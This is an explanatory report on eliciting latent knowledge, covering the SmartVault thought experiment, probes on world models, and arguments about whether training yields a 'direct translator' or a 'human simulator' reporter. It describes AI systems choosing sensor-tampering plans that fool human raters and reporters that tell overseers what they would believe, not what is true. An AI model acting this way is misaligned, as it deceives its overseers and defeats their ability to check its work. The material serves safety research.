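# World Models That Contain a Model of Their Own Human Overseers

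## World models, reporters and overseers

A world model is a machine-learning model that predicts what will be observed next in some environment, usually given an action that a machine or a person might take. A self-driving car can use one to predict what its cameras will record if it changes lanes, and a robot can use one to predict whether its gripper will close on a cup or knock it over. Researchers often use the term more loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) uses it for any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. This report uses the narrower sense and also calls such a model a predictor.

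Most environments worth predicting have people in them, so a good world model ends up representing something about people. Sometimes those people include the ones who judge the model's outputs or label its training data. This matters for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the AI safety problem of how to train a system to report what its world model represents when the only people available to teach it can be fooled by a good enough trick. If the world model also represents how those people judge things, a system that learns from their answers might learn to report their judgments instead of the facts.

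Zhu writes a world model of the narrower kind as $p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$, the probability of the next observation $o$ given the history $h$ and the action $a$ under consideration. In many current models, an encoder compresses the history into a list of numbers $z_t$, the latent state, and the model predicts $z_{t+1}$ from $z_t$ and $a_t$ instead of predicting pixels. To plan, a system proposes several sequences of actions, runs the model forward on each, and scores the predicted outcomes. It carries out the first step of the best sequence, then observes again and replans. Language models fit this description less obviously, but Zhu treats a network that predicts the next word as an implicit world model because text is full of events and their consequences.

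The scoring step needs a way to decide whether a predicted future is good. Often the natural choice is to have a person look at the prediction, but this causes problems.

### The SmartVault

The standard illustration comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report by the Alignment Research Center. A diamond is kept in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the actuators, so an AI operates them. Its core is a predictor that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show if the AI carries them out. People rate these predicted videos, another model learns to predict their ratings, and a search procedure looks for actions whose predicted video would be rated highly.

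Some action sequences are far too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after a thief has left with the real one. The predicted video would look perfect, so the search may well choose that sequence. More cameras would help up to a point, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them, partly because a sophisticated enough plan may fool any number of sensors, and partly because the owner would then be adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

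The predictor still correctly predicted what the hacked camera would show, so it presumably represented the hack somewhere in its computation. The owner lacks a way to extract that information. A reporter is a component that reads a world model's internal state and answers questions about what the model predicts, such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" In the SmartVault, the reporter is a second output branch that shares the computation the predictor uses to work out what is happening.

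The owner trains the reporter on answers from people called labelers, who can label only episodes they understand. Christiano and colleagues suggest using episodes in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is so crude that everyone watching notices. The hope is that a reporter that answers correctly in these episodes will still do so when a stronger AI runs the vault.

At least two quite different reporters would pass this training. A direct translator answers from what the world model represents as happening. Suppose the predictor keeps a record of what occupies each point in space, while the labelers think in categories like "in the vault", "in the robber's pack" and "out of the country". The direct translator finds the diamond's coordinates and checks which category they fall into. A human simulator answers with what a labeler would conclude from the observations. It takes the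 footage, the actions and the predicted footage, ignores everything else the predictor has worked out, and reasons from there as a labeler would. (In an earlier post, *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano called the two policies "intended" and "instrumental".)

Here is how each answers the question "Is the diamond in the room?"

| What happens | What the camera shows | Can labelers check it? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
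|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on its pedestal | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it off in plain view | The theft, then an empty pedestal | Yes | No | No |
| A thief tapes a photograph over the lens, then takes it | A hand, then a crooked photograph | Yes | No | No |
| A thief feeds the camera false footage, then takes it | The diamond | No | No | Yes |

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a write-up of a contest for solutions, includes an example in which a direct translator and a human simulator give different answers. A robber steals a diamond after covering the camera with a screen that shows a film of the undisturbed room. The screen takes a second to go up on the first attempt, half a second on the second, a quarter on the third, and so on, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames and the camera misses it. The ninth and tenth thefts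 are nearly identical, and a direct translator describes them the same way. A human simulator reports nine thefts and then a safe diamond, because a viewer could see the screen go up in the first nine attempts but not in the tenth.

On episodes that the labelers get right, the two reporters give identical answers and so earn identical scores in training. On episodes that the labelers get wrong, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces their mistakes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes both observations as theorems. If an evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every agent that performs optimally under all shifts in its environment is a simulator of the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that has no preference among equally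 capable agents may still produce such a simulator. The second theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but not how often real training would produce it, which is an empirical question.

Friedl and colleagues prefer the name "evaluation simulator", since the judge need not be human. Their example is a model that learns from an engineer's labels whether code is correct, and is then given code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. They also distinguish honesty, which means reporting what the system considers most probable, from truthfulness, which means reporting what is true. A direct translator is honest but not necessarily truthful, because if the world model is wrong about where the diamond is, its direct translator will be wrong too.

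### Reporters in practice

Nobody has built a SmartVault, but simple reporters are common. The most common kind is a probe, a simple and usually linear classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activations without changing the network. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the technique to a 2016 paper by Alain and Bengio, who used it to find what information can be read linearly at different points in a network. Developers now also use probes as safety monitors, because reusing activations the model has already produced takes much less compute than having a second language model read all of its output.

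A robot-grasping system by Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi (2026), in *ContactGuard*, is about as close to a working SmartVault reporter as the robotics literature offers. They trained a world model on robot recordings without any labels of success or failure. The model predicts a compact summary of three camera views, given the arm's planned movements. They then froze it, labeled roughly 250 grasp attempts for each kind of grasp, and fitted a linear probe to the predicted state just after contact:

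$$P(\text{fail}) = \sigma(w^\top z + b)$$

Here $z$ is the predicted latent state after standardization, $w$ and $b$ are the fitted weights, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a probability. If the probability is too high, the robot stops before it touches anything. The measure of success is AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case (here, a failed grasp) above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Over 50 live trials per task, Zheng and colleagues got between 0.90 for towels and 0.97 for boxes. A probe on the current state, without predicting what the movement would do, got 0.83 to 0.86. So a few hundred labels and one set of weights can be enough to read out something a world model predicts. The result doesn't distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator, since anyone can see whether a gripper is holding a cup.

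The main alternative to a probe is an extra prediction head that is trained together with the world model. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) trains a failure classifier jointly with the rest of the model on labels for every time step, so the encoder also learns features that help the classifier. A probe leaves the world model unchanged, whereas joint training lets the labels, and presumably any systematic errors in them, change what the world model represents.

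A single network can also serve as both world model and reporter. In *Semantic World Models*, Berg, Zhu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a vision-language model to take an image and a planned series of robot actions and answer plain-language questions about the result, such as whether the red cube tipped over. A planner then adjusted the actions until the model predicted the desired answers. This raised average success over the starting policies from 14% to 82% in one simulated environment and from 45% to 76% in another. As in the SmartVault, a planner optimized against a reporter's answers, but here the training answers came from the simulator's record of where the objects were, so there was no labeler to fool. For real-world data, which has no such record, Berg and colleagues suggest labeling the images with existing vision-language models, which they found to be 87–92% accurate. That would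 reintroduce a fallible labeler, and the reporter could learn any systematic mistakes it makes.

When people do the labeling, there can be very few of them. For the hardware experiments in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), the lead author labeled 1,300 robot trajectories in about two and a half hours, marking the frame in each failed trajectory from which all frames counted as failures. A human simulator for that system would simulate one person's quick judgments from video.

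A reporter also can't translate information that the world model doesn't represent. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. When the world model had learned from both an ordinary camera and an infrared one, the robot lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials. With the ordinary camera alone, it failed in 85% of trials. Probes on the encoded images suggested why, since the infrared image removed about 80% of the uncertainty about the safety label and the ordinary image only 22%. The SmartVault story assumes that the predictor represents the tampering, which somebody would have to check in a real system.

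The opposite mistake is to credit the world model with something that the probe worked out for itself. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reviews this worry and a remedy by Hewitt and Liang, which is to train the same kind of probe on a control task with random labels that it can solve only by memorizing. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), low selectivity leaves open whether the probe read the property off the representation. Suppose a probe on some world model predicts labelers' answers well. The world model may have already computed something like those answers, which would show that it contains a model of its labelers. Otherwise, the probe learned to compute them from the world model's representation of the scene, and its accuracy doesn't show that the world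 model contains a model of its labelers.

### What a world model may represent about people

"Contains a model of people" can mean at least four things, and they come apart in practice.

The most basic thing a world model can represent about people is how they move. The Waymo (2026) world model, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, generates camera and lidar data for simulated driving, including scenes such as a vehicle driving the wrong way. To be useful, it has to get the motion of other road users roughly right. It could do this without representing anything about why they move as they do.

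A model may go further and represent what people want and believe. The SmartVault's predictor might represent that the thief wants the diamond and thinks the guard has gone home, which would help it predict where the thief goes next. Representing the thief's beliefs doesn't by itself mean the predictor represents the labeler's, because the labeler is outside the scene, watching footage of it. The predictor could in principle use the same machinery to work out the labeler's beliefs, but something would have to apply that machinery to a viewer who has seen only this footage.

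Knowing how people would judge a scene is another kind of knowledge. It includes knowing whether an ordinary person shown this video would say that the diamond is in the room. A model with this knowledge could give that person's answer even when it also represents the answer as mistaken.

The most specific kind of knowledge is how the particular people who label the data would answer, given their instructions, habits and blind spots. In the rice-pouring task of Kim and colleagues, a spill counted only if more than five grains were visible in the camera image. Nobody could guess that rule from knowing how people in general feel about spilled rice. Engineers sometimes build this knowledge into models on purpose. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of work on disagreement between annotators, describes language-processing models that learn a separate vector for each annotator and can cover thousands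 of annotators with only a few labels from each. It is much less clear whether world models learn this knowledge when nobody deliberately teaches it.

A human simulator needs a model of how people in general would judge a scene, or of how its own labelers would answer. The general model is enough to imitate the labelers fairly well, except where they are unusual, while a model of the labelers themselves allows a close imitation. A model that only predicts how people move, or what the people in a scene want and believe, isn't enough.

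An overseer is anyone who judges a system's outputs or plans, including labelers. An overseer model is whatever part of a world model is enough to predict its overseers' judgments. It need not be a separate, identifiable module. Later sections cover which world models, from driving simulators to language models, contain an overseer model.

A reporter may find it easier to learn to imitate its labelers than to learn to translate, particularly if the world model already contains a model of the overseers. Christiano raised that possibility in *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, for systems whose main task already requires predicting humans.

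## Theory: what it costs a reporter to imitate its labelers

When every label is correct, a direct translator and a human simulator get the same training score, however much data there is. The one that training produces then depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to settle on some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Most of the theoretical arguments assume that training favors reporters with short descriptions, so they compare how many bits it takes to specify each reporter.

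A simplicity prior gives a reporter that takes $k$ bits to write down a starting probability proportional to $2^{-k}$, so every extra bit halves it. A reporter that is 100 bits shorter than its rival starts out about $10^{30}$ times as likely, and that ratio never changes if both fit the labels perfectly. Gradient descent, which trains neural networks, doesn't search for the shortest program, so a bit count is only a rough guide to what it will find. Developers do push training toward simpler reporters by using weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small, and by stopping training early.

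Christiano has given two accounts of what a reporter needs to imitate its labelers, and they seem to conflict. In the 2021 ELK report, a human simulator has to include an entire model of how people think, whereas in an earlier argument, imitating people requires almost nothing.

### Building a human model from scratch

The human simulator that Christiano and colleagues describe has to contain the labelers' whole model of the world, a procedure for reasoning with it, and a way to extract the footage from the predictor's internal state. A direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. A penalty on complexity might therefore seem enough to produce the translator, and training a separate reporter for each kind of question should help further. A translator that only reports where the diamonds are needs a handful of concepts, but a simulator still needs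 most of the human model, since a viewer might use almost any of their knowledge to decide whether a diamond is real.

Christiano and colleagues' counterexample is a very large predictor. The simulator's length depends only on the human model, so it stays fixed as the predictor grows, while the translator's length can keep growing. Suppose the question is how many people are in the room. The translation is short if the predictor tracks solid objects, but if it tracks molecules, atoms or fields, the translator has to bridge each additional layer. They see no obvious limit to this, and at some point the translator becomes longer than the human model, even for a single question.

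They concede that the example isn't particularly realistic and that the physical world has only finite complexity. They work through a more exact version in the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that evolves by three simple rules. The predictor simulates the cells. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 block, and they think in terms of a few types of object, such as one of size five that moves diagonally. The translator has to contain the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The simulator has to describe only how the objects behave, so its length grows more slowly. If the familiar objects are large enough, the translator is longer than the simulator.

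The Game of Life also shows that a translation can be long even when the predictor's own rules are short. But the example only proves that this can happen, and doesn't estimate how long a translator would be for any trained network. Christiano and colleagues expect real predictors to be messy, with most of their parameters outside any single coherent model of the world. As a caricature, they suggest that a method that works up to $10^9$ parameters in a tidy predictor might work up to $10^{12}$ in a messy one.

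### Pointing to people already in the model

Christiano's earlier argument starts from a predictor that already has to predict people, such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. A world model that can answer this from video of the past few days must represent a good deal about Alice, and a good enough one could also predict what a labeler will write about her. The human simulator can then use the world model's own model of humans. All it has to add is a pointer, the small part of a reporter that selects a quantity the world model already computes, in this case the answer that will end up in the training set. A translator still has to specify how the model's internal variables correspond to words, and much of the meaning of natural language can't be compressed.

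For concreteness, Christiano supposed that the world model takes a trillion bits to specify, the pointer 1,000 and the translator 10,000. A difference of 9,000 bits looks negligible next to a trillion. But both systems contain the same world model, so the trillion cancels, and a simplicity prior favors the simulator by a factor of $2^{9000}$. These figures are made up, and the argument needs only that the pointer is shorter. (Christiano used them to motivate a training scheme with two answering heads, which the next section covers.)

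### When each reporter wins

The two accounts are about different world models. In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a real predictor would need a good model of human behavior, and that a reporter trained jointly with it would almost inevitably reuse that model. They set this case aside because they think the case where the reporter learns a model of people from scratch is harder. A method that stopped the reporter from reusing the predictor's model wouldn't stop it from learning its own. The from-scratch case also applies to predictors in any domain, whether or not they have learned about people.

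A worked example shows how the accounts fit together. Let $T$ be the length of the translator, $P$ the length of the pointer and $H$ the length of a human model built from scratch, all in bits. Let $r$ be the share of that human model that the world model already supplies in a form the reporter can use. The simulator can either build everything itself or point to what exists and build the rest, so its cost is

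$$C_{\text{sim}} = \min\{H,\; P + (1-r)H\}.$$

The numbers here are illustrative, with $P = 1{,}000$ taken from Christiano and $H$ assumed to be $50{,}000$. A physics-only model, trained on falling and colliding objects, has $r = 0$. A model that represents how pedestrians move has $r = 0.1$, which may be too high, because knowing someone's gait and walking speed helps little in predicting whether a photograph taped over a lens would fool them. A model trained on human text has $r = 1$. The table gives the shorter reporter for four values of $T$.

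| World model | Simulator's cost | $T = 500$ | $T = 10{,}000$ | $T = 48{,}000$ | $T = 100{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics only | 50,000 | Translator | Translator | Translator | Simulator |
| Pedestrian motion | 46,000 | Translator | Translator | Simulator | Simulator |
| Human text | 1,000 | Translator | Simulator | Simulator | Simulator |

In the earlier argument, which uses Christiano's $T$ of 10,000, the translator is 40,000 bits shorter than the simulator for the physics-only model and 36,000 bits shorter for the pedestrian model, while the simulator is 9,000 bits shorter for the text model. The 2021 counterexample is the case where $T$ exceeds 50,000, which makes the simulator shorter in every row, including the one with no people. So whether a world model contains an overseer model affects which reporter is shorter only when $T$ lies between $P$ and $H$. Below that range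 the translator is shorter regardless, and above it the simulator is.

Nobody knows where real systems fall, and the result depends heavily on how $T$ scales. If a translator were always a thousandth as long as its predictor, it would take a billion bits for Christiano's trillion-bit world model, far more than any plausible $H$ in this example. Christiano's 10,000 bits is a hundred-millionth of the world model's length.

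The zero in the physics-only row is also an oversimplification. In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, Christiano argues that some information about people will leak into almost any training environment, because human artifacts reveal how people reason and which concepts come naturally to them. A reporter could use this partial knowledge and fall somewhere between a translator and a simulator. Christiano adds that the labels contain enough information to infer the labelers' model of the world. Keeping people out of the predictor's training data therefore prevents the reporter from reusing a ready-made model of humans in the predictor, but the reporter could still learn one from scratch.

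That route takes many labels. With the inputs and the training procedure fixed, 250 yes-or-no labels can lead to at most $2^{250}$ different reporters. The robot-grasping probe described earlier had roughly that many labels per kind of grasp, so it can't have learned a 50,000-bit human model from them. A reporter trained on so little data has to rely on something the world model already computes, or on whatever its architecture favored from the start. The pointer is therefore the more realistic worry when labels are few.

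### Few bits, little computation, easy to read out

A reporter's complexity can be measured by the length of its description, how long it takes to run, or whether a linear probe can do its job. These measures often give different rankings. For example, "try every key until the message makes sense" is a short instruction, but carrying it out could take longer than the age of the universe. A table with a stored answer for every possible question is fast to use but enormously long.

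Linear readability is also distinct from description length. A linear probe that works well need not have a short description. A probe on 4,096 activations with 16-bit weights takes up to 65,536 bits to write down, while naming one of those activations takes 12. Conversely, a quantity with a short description may not be linearly readable. Christiano and colleagues imagine a translator that detects a diamond by checking whether the 38th and 187th variables in the predictor are equal. This check takes very few bits to specify, but no weighted sum of two on-off variables determines whether they match. A linear probe on those variables would miss a quantity that a slightly more flexible reporter could easily pick up.

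Imitating the labelers may take few bits even if a probe fails to find their likely judgment in a network's activations. When asked, a language model might be able to work out what a viewer would say, even if it hadn't done so while processing the scene. The ability would then be in the weights, and the activations would not contain the judgment.

Of the three costs, description length is the hardest to measure directly, but there is a way to estimate how much information a reporter had to take from its labels. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, start from a sender who transmits the training labels one by one to somebody with an identical copy of the model. A label that the model already predicts well takes few bits to send, and a surprising one takes many. Both copies train on each label before the sender transmits the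 next one. The excess description length (EDL) is the total cost minus what the finished model would need for the same number of fresh labels:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

Here $\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i)$ is the loss on label $y_i$ for input $x_i$ before the model has trained on it, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the finished model's average loss on new examples. Donoway and colleagues use the measure to distinguish eliciting an ability that a model already has from teaching it a new one. A reporter that predicts its labelers well after absorbing very little information was probably using something the model already contained. The measure depends on the training procedure. Some of the early loss may also come from learning the answer format, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. The measure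 can't identify which reporter training produced, since a translator and a simulator can learn from the same labels.

Pointers can be very short by this measure. Choosing among $m$ equally likely candidates takes $\log_2 m$ bits, and Donoway and colleagues note that one example can settle the choice if only one candidate predicts its label. Tasks with many parts take longer to teach. If a learner must see each of $n$ concepts at least once and they appear at random, it needs about $n \log n$ examples (natural logarithm), or roughly 7,500 for 1,000 concepts. This suggests that a pointer gives a reporter an advantage that the bit counts don't show. Once learned, a pointer to what the labelers would say works for every concept they use, whereas a translator built from scratch may need examples of each.

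Experiments on language models suggest that short pointers are common. *Bits That Count* (2026) found that when training elicits an ability instead of teaching it, a few bits in a single example are often enough to reach a large share of a model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) found that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fine-tuned one. A hundred 16-bit parameters hold at most 1,600 bits, so Christiano's made-up figure of 1,000 bits was a reasonable order of magnitude. These results concern abilities in general, but a translator could be just as short if the model already represents what is happening in terms close to human ones.

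### Reusing the predictor's inference

A penalty on computation time seems to favor the translator more than a penalty on length does, but this advantage may disappear as the predictor grows. A human simulator has to reason through the whole scene as a person would before it can answer even one question, while a translator can look the answer up. Christiano and colleagues note that looking things up also gets slower in larger predictors. In a predictor with $10^{13}$ variables, almost any question might require reading a great many of them. If human-style reasoning took a fixed amount of time, the penalty would again favor the simulator once the predictor was large enough.

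But imitating the labelers doesn't take a fixed amount of time. Working out the best explanation of some footage can be arbitrarily hard, and a simulator that runs for longer will often give better answers. The predictor has already done much of this work to predict the footage, and the translator can reuse it. Christiano and colleagues think the amount of computation this saves might grow with the predictor, giving the translator a lasting advantage.

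One of their other examples, in which a person secretly operates the vault, shows how this could work. Suppose a person could think of a hundred software flaws in the camera. The operator tampers with the camera using flaw 9 and then labels the episode, so the label is correct. An observer sees the same footage and actions, checks flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong, and concludes that the diamond is safe. To match the operator's label, a simulator has to search through the flaws until it reaches the ninth. The predictor already found that flaw when it worked out what the camera would show, so a translator can read off the result. With a hundred flaws, this saves a modest amount of computation, but the number of possible explanations is often exponentially large.

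The translator gains an advantage by reusing the predictor's work only when the predictor has solved a hard inference problem, the label reflects the solution, and the simulator has no quicker way to reach it. The training set may contain few such cases. If nearly all the questions are easy, the simulator's reasoning takes little computation. If a case depends on decrypting a message that the predictor can't decrypt, the translator has nothing to reuse and both reporters fail. Christiano and colleagues are still more hopeful about overcoming this counterexample than the one about complexity, because they can't rule out a training set on which translation would be clearly faster.

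Their Game of Life analysis gives the opposite result. Checking whether a pattern of cells is present takes time proportional to the number of cells, while checking coarse observations against a history of objects takes time that grows more slowly. For large enough objects, the simulator is therefore faster as well as shorter. But this compares only growth rates. Their simulator has to go through every possible history of the objects, and there could be so many that it becomes faster only for absurdly large objects.

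An overseer model can remove the translator's advantage if the predictor has already run it. If the predictor has to predict the labeler's answer, perhaps because scenes and ratings appear together in its training data, then it has already simulated the labeler, and the simulator can reuse that computation too. If the predictor has only a general ability to model people, the simulator still has to apply that ability to a viewer of this particular footage, and a time penalty would count the extra computation.

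### Knowledge of people includes knowledge of language

Most of Christiano's 10,000 bits for translation go to spelling out what words mean, and a world model that can predict what people say about diamonds must already contain much of what "diamond" means. Training on human text reduces the bits the simulator needs from $H$ to $P$, and it may reduce $T$ as well. In the illustrative example, if knowledge of language saved the translator 8,000 of its 10,000 bits, it would need 2,000, which is still more than the pointer needs. If it saved 9,500, the translator would need only 500, which is fewer than the pointer needs.

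How much work a translator can avoid by reusing the world model's human concepts depends on what the world model uses them for. It may track events in roughly human terms because that's an efficient way to predict what comes next. In that case, the world model already represents "the diamond is gone", and a reporter can select it. Or it may predict events through some unfamiliar representation and use human concepts only to predict what people will say. The translator would then still have to connect those concepts to the events. Christiano and colleagues consider both possible for large language models, and they think models may become harder to understand as they reach and surpass human abilities.

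They are quite skeptical that having people inside the predictor would help the translator overall. Their argument concerns training methods that reward a reporter for helping to describe the predictor compactly. A translator contains information about how people use words, which saves some bits in describing the people in the predictor. But a simulator contains a full account of how people answer questions, which saves just as many. The two savings cancel, so the translator compares with the simulator just as it would if the predictor had no people in it.

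This seems right for a predictor that has human concepts only in its model of people, but weaker for one that also uses them to represent events, because a translator for that predictor is little more than a pointer. Suppose a language model reads a story in which a thief swaps a diamond for a fake while the guard is asleep. To continue the story well, it has to track both the swap and the guard's belief that nothing has happened. If each has its own feature in the network, selecting one takes about as many bits as selecting the other, and $T$ is close to $P$. In discussing interpretability, Christiano and colleagues note that somebody looking for a neuron that represents the diamond's presence might find one that represents a human's belief that the diamond is there, although they think its connections to other neurons might reveal the difference.

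$P$ can also be larger than it first appears, because the guard's belief is not the labeler's judgment. A pointer to the labeler's judgment has to specify whose judgment it is, what that person has seen and what instructions they follow, such as the five-grain rule in the rice-pouring task. A world model that represents its own labeling process already contains these details together. If it has only general knowledge of people, the pointer has to assemble them and could easily be longer than a translator. Imitation through a short pointer is therefore most plausible for world models that represent how their own training labels are produced.

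### Errors in the labels

All of these comparisons assume perfect labels. When labelers make predictable mistakes, the simulator fits the data better, and a difference in length only delays when training favors it.

The delay is easy to estimate in the illustrative example. Suppose labelers get a share $\varepsilon$ of yes-or-no questions wrong and the simulator predicts every one of their answers. The best a translator can do is to allow for that error rate without knowing where the errors fall. This costs it $h(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon \log_2 \varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$ bits per label, and the simulator pulls ahead after $n$ labels once

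$$n\,h(\varepsilon) > C_{\text{sim}} - T.$$

For the physics-only model with $T = 10{,}000$, the right-hand side is 40,000 bits. At an error rate of 1%, the translator loses about 0.08 bits per label, so its initial advantage is gone after about half a million labels. At 0.1%, the advantage lasts for about 3.5 million labels. The advantage is fixed while the penalty grows with each label, so enough data favors the simulator however large the advantage is.

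Only predictable errors have this effect. Donoway and colleagues show that purely random labels have an expected EDL of zero, because memorizing them doesn't help to predict new ones. A labeler who occasionally presses the wrong button adds noise that neither reporter can predict. For an error to have this effect, the world model also has to represent both the truth and the mistake. Christiano gives the example of a labeler who overlooks a partly hidden chair when counting the chairs in a room. The simulator has no advantage over the translator if the world model misses the chair too, because the translator then makes the same mistake, or if the world model represents the chair but can't predict the oversight.

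However, correct answers can also favor the simulator. Christiano and colleagues observe that when training rewards exact imitation, anything arbitrary in the labelers' answers counts as an imperfection that a simulator can copy but a translator can't. Examples would include habits of phrasing and a particular way of rounding numbers.

Researchers disagree about how central this problem is. According to Christiano and colleagues, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, treated errors in the data as a main obstacle because the best possible predictor of a person's labels will always use a model of that person. Christiano and colleagues are more concerned with inductive bias. They argue that perfect data could still produce a simulator, and that a training method that favored the translator on perfect data would also tolerate some errors. If the translator needed only 10,000 labels,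 an error rate well below one in 10,000 would be safe, but if it needed a billion, the rate would have to be about one in a billion. They also warn that letting the reporter share parameters with the predictor, an obvious way to make it learn from fewer labels, could make imitation easier.

Their ordering makes sense for world models where the translator has a large head start, because the head start provides the tolerance for errors. For a model trained on human text, the head start may be small or negative. If "the diamond is there" and "a viewer would think the diamond is there" are both single features, they are equally easy to select, and one example on which they differ could settle which one the reporter uses. An episode in which a false camera feed fools the labeler is such an example, and its label matches the wrong feature. Experiments with deliberately mislabeled data can measure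 how readily models pick up errors of this kind.

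## Theory: training methods meant to discourage imitation of labelers

A direct translator and a human simulator can both fit correct labels, so a developer who wants the translator needs a training method that favors it for some other reason. Researchers proposed many such methods in 2021 and 2022, and the Alignment Research Center held a contest for them in early 2022. The contest received 197 entries and awarded $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000. An entry won a prize if it survived every counterexample the center had already listed, and the center then published further counterexamples to the winning ideas. A counterexample only has to describe a possible situation in which the method would still produce a simulator, so a method that has one isn't guaranteed to work, but it might still work on real systems.

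### Learning both reporters together

In 2021 Christiano designed a scheme for world models that already contain a model of people. In his made-up example, a pointer to the labelers' answers takes 1,000 bits, while a translator takes 10,000 because it has to spell out what words mean. The scheme specifies the meanings of words first, then uses them to describe the people in fewer bits.

The network has a single world model and two output heads, one that translates and one that gives the answer a labeler would give. Training sets the parameters in two stages. The first stage sets both heads and about half of the world model, leaving out everything about how people answer questions. The second stage fills in the rest, people included, on the condition that the two heads agree on a set of questions with trustworthy answers. If the world model takes $N$ bits, the total is

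$$(N/2 + 11{,}000) + (N/2 - 10{,}000) = N + 1{,}000.$$

The first bracket is half of the world model plus both heads. The second is the other half, minus the bits that the agreement condition saves. The saving comes from treating the second half as if it were drawn at random, over and over, until the heads agree. If only one in $2^{10{,}000}$ possible models of people matches the translating head's use of words, the condition supplies 10,000 bits of information about people that the network would otherwise have to specify. The total equals the number of bits needed for a world model with only a simulator, so the translator's 9,000-bit disadvantage is gone.

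Scherlis (2022), in *Understanding the two-head strategy for teaching ML to answer questions honestly*, writes the effect of the condition as

$$p_G(a,b) = \frac{p(a,b)}{p(G \mid a)}.$$

Here $a$ stands for the parameters set in the first stage, $b$ for those set in the second, and $G$ for agreement between the heads. If both heads imitate the labelers, they agree whatever the people are like, so $p(G \mid a) = 1$ and the condition changes nothing. If one head translates, $p(G \mid a)$ is about $2^{-10{,}000}$. Dividing by it makes that network $2^{10{,}000}$ times as likely, which offsets the translating head's lower prior probability.

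This calculation assumes that a random model of people is no better at using language than a random translator. If random models of people tended to use language correctly, agreement between the heads would be less surprising and would save less. It is also infeasible to redraw half of a large network until its heads agree, so Christiano hoped to approximate this by alternating between two sets of training steps, much as developers train generative adversarial networks, in which two networks compete.

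At best this produces a tie, so Christiano added a second way of labeling. In the simple process, somebody on the scene answers the question. In the complex process, people gather camera footage, many witnesses' answers and computer records, get help from AI systems, and work out the best answer they can. A small dataset, on which the simple process is right, is used to check that the heads agree. A larger dataset trains the first head, whose answers people will use. It contains the small dataset plus perhaps a tenth as many cases in which the simple process errs and the complex process catches the mistake. A head that imitates the simple process gets those added cases wrong.

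The first head could still imitate the complex process, which Christiano supposed would take 2,000 bits. The table shows how many bits each combination of heads takes, beyond the $N$ bits for the world model.

| First head | Second head | Cost of heads | Saved by agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translates | Imitates simple process | 11,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Translates | Imitates complex process | 12,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
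| Translates | Translates | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Imitates complex process | Imitates simple process | At least 2,000 | Assumed under 1,000 | Over 1,000 |
| Imitates complex process | Imitates complex process | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Imitates complex process | Translates | 12,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Imitates simple process | Any | Doesn't fit the larger dataset | | |

The combination Christiano wanted, in the top row, has the lowest figure of those that fit the data. Christiano called the assumptions behind these figures somewhat heroic. One is that the complex process is harder to predict than the simple one. This could be true if the complex process involves AI assistants as large as the network, which the network can't easily simulate. The Alignment Research Center raised a related worry about contest entries that train on a series of increasingly careful overseers. The reporter may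 learn to imitate an overseer who is more careful than any in the series but can still be fooled.

### Objections to the two-headed scheme

Evan Hubinger worked on the scheme with Christiano and found many problems with it, which he describes in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (Hubinger, 2021). Most arise because the agreement condition can also enforce unrelated requirements. Training could produce a network whose heads disagree whenever such a requirement fails. The second stage would then fill in only world models that meet the requirement, which can save bits without any translation.

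For example, a network with two imitating heads could require its world model to be logically consistent. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that this saves 500,000 bits. A network with a translating head can require both consistency and agreement between its heads. But if people in a consistent world model already tend to speak correctly, the two requirements together might save only 504,000 bits. The translating network then needs $N + 11{,}000 - 504{,}000$ bits, which is 6,000 more than the imitating network's $N + 1{,}000 - 500{,}000$.

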